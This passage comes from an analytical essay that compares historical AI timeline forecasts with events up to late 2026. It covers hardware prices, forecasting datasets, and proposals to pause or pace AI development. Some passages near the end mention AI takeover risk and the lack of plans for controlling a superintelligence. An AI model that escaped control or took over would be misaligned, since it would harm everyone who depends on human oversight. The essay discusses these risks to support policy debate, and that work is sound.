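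Muehlhauser doubted more precise forecasts largely because of software. In 1997 Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play chess at Kasparov's level. In 2003 Deep Junior did it with a hundredth of that. Better programming had saved as much computation in six years as Moore's law would in ten, and a graph of chip prices would not have shown the gain. Mathematical insights have also been hard to predict. In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that all of them would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a proof of a certain result about transcendental numbers. The result about transcendental numbers was proved within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when Muehlhauser wrote in 2013.

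But Muehlhauser also gave an example where extending a trend had worked. At the 1989 computer chess championship, 43 participants guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. One person got the right year, 13 guessed too early, and 29 guessed too late or said it would never happen. Kurzweil and others who extended the trend in how well chess programs played were almost exactly right. That trend measured the ability they wanted to predict, and nobody had a similar measure for general intelligence.

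The model also assumes that early work is useful. Goertzel and Legg had both doubted that anyone could do much about safety before knowing how the AI would work. If they were right, an early start would save less time than the table suggests, even with AI only twenty years away. Yudkowsky pointed to three research agendas on problems that people could already study, and thought that anyone who disliked all of them should spend two hours looking for something better. His advice is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the problems people could study in 2017 were the ones that would matter.

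### Kelly's claim about lifetimes

Other critics thought dated forecasts revealed more about the forecasters than about AI. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog The Technium, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly claimed that people expect the Singularity just in time to save them from death. He got the idea from Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, some of whose colleagues hoped to live on by copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk, Maes had collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the year each predictor would turn 70. The years matched, but she didn't keep the data.

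Kelly therefore made his own chart. In half of the cases, the predictor expected to see the Singularity if he lived to 100. This is weak support for a law about "most favorable predictions", especially since few people live that long. Kelly's version is also much weaker than Maes's. Maes found that the dates clustered around the end of the predictor's life, but any date within the predictor's lifetime satisfies Kelly's law. For example, a 35-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits the law even if he never considered his own death.

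The chart also mixed different kinds of dates. It listed Yudkowsky at 2005, a target he thought he might reach with $100 million a year. Bostrom's entry was 2004, the earliest year in which he had expected a supercomputer to match a brain. Yudkowsky was born in September 1979 and would have been about 30 at his deadline, so his dates fit Kelly's law but not Maes's pattern. His wish to save his four grandparents is closer to the motive Maes had in mind.

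Horgan put a similar objection to Yudkowsky, calling the Singularity an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to predict facts about the world "by psychoanalyzing people", and that this never works. He was right that a hopeful person's forecast can be correct, but when a date rests on little except the forecaster's judgement, readers can fairly ask what might have influenced that judgement.

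### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested Kelly's claim on a larger collection of predictions. Researchers for the Singularity Institute had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the author gave a range.

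The predictor's date of death could be estimated for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of those, or 22 percent, put AI within five years of that date. This is good evidence against Maes's pattern, but it doesn't test Kelly's weaker law, which covers any date before death.

The study did find some support for another old joke, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. One explanation is that a date in that range is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too late for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career.

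| Predictors | Predictions | AI in 16–25 years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 | 39% |

Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' cluster weak evidence of a preference for such dates. They were more troubled by how closely the experts' predictions resembled those of journalists and amateurs, as well as 15 predictions that had already failed. They concluded that expertise added nothing. But journalists often get their dates from experts, which would also make the two groups look alike. The disagreement among the experts is a stronger reason to doubt them, since their dates were commonly fifty years apart and most had to be wrong.

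Only some of the dates in this history fit the joke. Good's 1970 guess was 24 years ahead, and Yudkowsky's 1996 guess was 25. But Moravec in 1988 looked 40 years ahead, Kurzweil in 1999 looked 30, and Yudkowsky in 2001 expected to wait only seven.

Armstrong and Sotala had a better objection to dates drawn from computing trends. They distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a fairly predictable amount of work, from progress by insight, which people can hardly predict. Forecasters who rely on Moore's law treat AI as pure grind. Their forecasts are valid only if they show that AI needs no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that they often didn't.

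### Later analysis of the same data

The research project AI Impacts later edited and reanalysed the collection. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted wait. The correlation would have been −1 if everyone had predicted AI for the year they turned 80, because each extra year of age would have shortened the wait by a year. AI Impacts concluded that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

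The median prediction in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* was that AI would be more likely than not by 2037. Predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits for AI, but this is weak evidence that the date keeps receding. AI Impacts (2015) pointed out that the similarity is unsurprising because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. However, all six predictions made before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only (½)⁶ = 1.6 percent of the time.

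The new analysis did find that people working on AGI expected it substantially sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests this is because people who think AI is close are more likely to go into the field, though AGI researchers might also know more about it. It estimates that this selection makes experts' dates too early by decades, and that the effect is stronger for AGI researchers. Muehlhauser had noticed a related problem in 2013, that people who expect AI soon are also more likely to publish a prediction. Both effects would have been strong among the people who joined the Singularity Institute in its first years, when its plan was to finish an AI within a decade.

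## How the dates compare with events up to December 2026

Most of the forecasts and targets that have come due have failed. The table lists the main ones, including the nanotechnology dates that shaped some of the plans.

| Author, year made | Event and date | Basis | Use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | Useful artificial brain, 1972–1989 | Guess | None | Missed |
| Good, 1962 and 1970 | Intelligence explosion, 1978, then 1994 ± 10 years | Guess | None | Missed |
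| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Infinite population, late 2026 | Population curve | Case for birth control | Missed |
| Moravec, 1974 | Human-level machine, about 1984, given an Apollo-sized project | Transistor prices | Case for bigger computers | Nobody tried |
| Moravec, late 1970s | The same on a supercomputer, late 1990s | Computing trend | The same | Hardware came, AI didn't |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human equivalence, 2028 | Computing trend | Welcomed successors | Open |
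| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 computer matching a brain, 2025–2030; human-level robots, about 2040 | Retina and computing trend | Planned commercial robots | Hardware close; robots open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Means of creating superhuman intelligence, by 2023; Singularity, 2005–2030 | Computing trend, several routes | Case for amplifying human intelligence | First missed; second open |
| Drexler, 1995 | Nanotechnology, 2015 | Judgement | No plan tied to the year | Missed |
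| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Computers match a brain, 2021, and reach infinite power, 2025 | Moore's law and feedback | Told readers to hurry | Infinity missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010; AI in 2020 | Expert opinion; judgement | Set his deadline | Both missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Target: seed AI, 2005–2010 | Nanotechnology date | Plan for the Institute | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Singularity, 2005–2020 | Judgement, lower brain estimate | Institute's schedule | Missed |
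| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence by about 2033 | Computing trend, guess about neuroscience | None; favoured patience | Open |
| Hanson, 1998 | Much faster economic growth, about 2150 | Economic history | Criticism of Vinge | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Turing test, about 2020 | Computing trend | Popular writing | Replaced by 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Turing test, 2029 | Computing and brain scanning | Public bet | Open |
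| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity, 2045 | Computing trend | Popular writing | Open |
| Joy, 2000 | Nanotechnology, about 2020; hardware for intelligent robots, 2030 | Molecular circuits, Moore's law | Call for relinquishment | First missed; second open |
| Worley, undated | Singularity by about 2030 | Opinion among Singularitarians | Case for joining in | Open |
| Goertzel, 2006 | Positive Singularity in ten years, with real effort | Judgement | Promoted AI research | Too vague |
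| Legg, 2009 | Human-level AI, most likely 2025, average 2028 | Computing trend, guess about algorithms | Case for safety work | Open |

The only AI forecasts not yet proven wrong are those whose dates have not passed. Late years picked at random would have the same record, so the table can't show which method was best. The hardware forecasts behind the dates are easier to evaluate.

### The price of a brain

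Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 operations per second between 2025 and 2030. The research group Epoch AI estimates what buyers of AI chips get for their money. It multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 of these "bit-operations" per second. With 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI, that comes to

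1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 16 ≈ 8.8 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar

| Operations per second | Forecast | Price of the chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec's brain) | $1,000 in 2025–2030 | $1,100 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil's) | $1,000 by 2020 | $114,000 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's upper figure) | The best supercomputer, 2015–2024 | $1.1 million |

Moravec was almost exactly right. A chip needs a computer around it, which roughly doubles the price. The research firm Bernstein estimated that the processors and their fast memory make up a little over half the cost of a $9.1 million rack of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, Wallstreetcn reported in June 2026. But inflation roughly cancels out this doubling, since $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 today.

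Moravec had a personal computer in mind, though, and individuals pay far more than these averages. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090 graphics card at about 10^14 ordinary 32-bit operations per second. The card once sold for under $2,000, but the cheapest at a large American retailer in mid-November 2026 was $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. If its price now halves every 1.7 years, the rate at which Epoch finds AI computing getting cheaper, it will reach $2,000 in late 2029. That would still be within Moravec's range, but prices were supposed to fall every year, and this card's price rose in 2026.

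Kurzweil's forecast did much worse. Even after allowing for inflation since 2005, 10^16 operations per second still cost about 70 times what he expected them to cost in 2020. At Epoch's rate, they will reach his price in about 2036. His 2045 date depends on $1,000 buying 10^26 operations per second, which at the same rate would happen in the 2090s. Epoch's trend covers only three years and moved in spurts, so the decade is a rough estimate, but the shortfall is far too large for a year or two of fast progress to close.

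The supercomputer forecasts were more accurate. Japan's K computer reached 10^16 operations per second in 2011, about a year after Kurzweil expected, and the American machine Summit passed 10^17 in 2018, near the early end of Bostrom's range.

Moravec was wrong about the budget. He thought nobody would tie up an expensive machine to imitate a human, so he based his date on when a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough. Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, saw no reason to wait that long, because a computer that lasts three years and does the work of someone paid $50 an hour is worth about $1 million. Companies should therefore want one long before it costs $1,000. By Epoch's figures, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, enough to match the computing power of 50 million human brains by Moravec's estimate, or 50,000 by Bostrom's upper estimate.

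Grace also worked out that the computing power Moravec thought would match a human brain cost about $3 an hour in 2015, and that it had become cheaper than a worker on $100 an hour in about 2009. If Moravec was right about the brain, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It hadn't, so one of those assumptions was wrong. Grace quotes Moravec as writing in 2009 that costs had been falling more slowly since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, but his original curve turned out to be the better forecast.

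### What AI can do, by each author's definition

The best evidence on whether an intelligence explosion has started comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI is responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors, who belong to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, take these figures to mean that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

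This is a weak form of the feedback that Good described and that Yudkowsky turned into a four-year series in 1996. It falls short of Yudkowsky's seed AI. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI couldn't yet build its successor without human intervention but might be able to soon.

Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's superintelligence would both far surpass the best people at practically all intellectual work. The AI Futures Project treats even a slightly easier milestone, an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, as still to come. Vinge's Singularity requires minds greater than human, so it hasn't happened either. But in 1998 he proposed judging its likelihood by whether programmers turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology. Developers now train neural networks whose abilities often surprise them, so by that test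 he should have become more confident that the Singularity would happen.

Kurzweil's criterion is harder to apply. He has bet that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, but passing requires a machine to hide any abilities that would show it isn't human. A system could therefore greatly change how a laboratory works and still fail the test. Moravec's criterion includes physical abilities, while current forecasts mostly concern office work and research. An AI could satisfy those forecasts without being able to do physical tasks such as clearing a table.

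Legg set the lowest bar with his "minimal AGI", and in December 2025 he still gave it only even odds by 2028.

### The nanotechnology dates

Nobody has built the machines that Drexler described. Yudkowsky gave a 50 percent chance that they would exist by 2010, and his older 95 percent range ended in 2020 without them. Drexler's date of 2015 and Joy's date of 2020 were wrong too. The 25 years that Kurzweil allowed for self-copying nanomachines have also just ended.

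All of these dates came mainly from judgement. Yudkowsky considered only one measured trend, which pointed to about 2035, and set it aside. That date has not arrived yet and may also prove wrong, but in this case he did worse by ignoring the trend than he would have done by trusting it.

Yudkowsky's plan also assumed that nanotechnology was ten years ahead of AI. AI is now well ahead, and fear of nanotechnology contributed little to its lead.

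### 2029 and 2030 beside current forecasts

Forecasters disagree widely about whether Kurzweil's 2029 and the end of Vinge's window in 2030 are too early. The AI Futures Project's forecast, published on 10 November 2026, puts the decisive events before both dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel that answered between 20 April and 11 May. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records at prediction.

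| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Panel's experts | AI on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |
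| Panel's superforecasters | The same | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The AI Futures Project's first event concerns a single occupation inside one company, so it could easily come years before the others. The panel's event also requires the AI to do at least 90 percent of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that such an AI exists. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

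These differences explain only part of the gap, because the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. An AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would already have most of the abilities in the panel's definition. Its owner might keep it private for a while, or it might be expensive to run, but such delays are unlikely to last twenty years. The experts' median answers also imply only about a 20 percent chance by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), which is incompatible with a roughly even chance of something harder before 2028.

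METR measures how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the longest tasks an AI can do reliably. The median expert on the panel expected that at the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. AI was already progressing faster than that forecast. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, although METR's estimate came out after the panel had answered.

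The AI Futures Project was also too cautious. In August its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. But its new dates rely heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The low end would be much less alarming, because AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times.

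Others moved their dates at about the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Legg, now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

### If one of the dates comes true

If human-level AI arrives in 2028, the forecasts by Kurzweil, Vinge, Legg and Moravec will all look good, but a correct date is weak evidence for the method behind it. If ten people in 1999 had each picked a year at random from the next fifty, each would have had a 14 percent chance of landing within three years of 2028, and there would have been a 78 percent chance that at least one of them did.

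The steps behind Kurzweil's 2029 date are better evidence about his reasoning than the date itself. He expected cheap hardware by 2020 and detailed models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. The hardware is late, and developers have advanced AI without the brain models. If a machine passes his version of the Turing test in 2029, his date will be right because these two errors offset each other.

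Moravec accurately forecast when the hardware would arrive but left out training. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations. The computer Moravec forecast, running 10^14 operations a second, would need about 6,300 years for that, so the AI of its time had to be trained in enormous data centres.

Legg's argument that more computing power and data would lead people to the right algorithms holds up best, because it is close to what happened. It is also much looser than a calculation based on the retina, and would have supported a date of 2022 or 2040 almost as well.

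Newer forecasters try to extend trends in what AI can do, much as people once extended the ratings of chess programs. They still have to decide what level of ability the trend must reach. The AI Futures Project originally predicted when AI would replace programmers by extending METR's task lengths. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing a programmer, or whether any finite length does. Moravec had the same difficulty in deciding how much computing power would match a brain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to what they want to predict but depends partly on programmers' own reports.

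In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues chose 2027 as the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). For example, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

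### A near date and a call to slow down

*AI 2027* extended trends to a date only two years away, much as Yudkowsky had hoped for a Singularity by 2008. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy, and it recommended no policy. But in a plan written with two others, four of its five authors asked governments to delay superintelligence.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July, sets out a plan called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Even this slower world changes extremely fast. Only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

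AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives two main reasons for delay: the companies have no adequate plan for controlling a superintelligence, and if one of them did succeed, a handful of people might gain control of the world. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the winner of a race to have only a small lead, and they don't trust it to use that lead to make AI safe. Yudkowsky in 2000 wanted a small private team to finish first and keep politicians out of the way, because he saw AI as the rescue from another danger and delay looked deadly to him. Kokotajlo's group favors delay because it sees AI itself as the danger and wants people to have time to deal with it.

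In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also argue that the American government could start slowing its companies with almost no preparation. They suggest starting with a temporary pause, after which regulators could require companies to use, for example, 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Or regulators could make companies wait about nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. The most ambitious option is a legal limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors. Their example, less than 1 percent existential risk a month, is surprisingly loose, because a company that stayed at the limit would run a risk of more than 11 percent a year.

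Vinge had objected that a ban only lets someone else get there first. Lifland and his co-authors answer that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. That would reduce the problem but not remove it, since China can also do its own research.

Amodei still thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, sees great benefits in the technology, and believes people can build it safely, though he supports giving the government power to block dangerous models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also supports that power. He expects the government's decisions to be contested, but he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks for everyone. However, he thinks making superintelligence safe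 will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown won't be enough. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If China refused to cooperate, he would want America to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

The case for delay doesn't depend on the 2027 date, and the range given in July for AI smarter than humans was one to ten years. The suggestion in August was that it might be better to start with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later. The November forecast made this more urgent, because an agreement in 2029 would probably come too late if AI takes over AI research in 2027. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that auditors check how companies use their computers and that companies put no more than 15 percent of their computing power into making AI more capable.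 It estimates that starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which it describes as too short to prevent an AI takeover by itself. Governments would have to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

Plan S comes from MIRI, the former Singularity Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely. MIRI accepts that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that the delay would hurt industry and financial markets, but it considers a race more dangerous.
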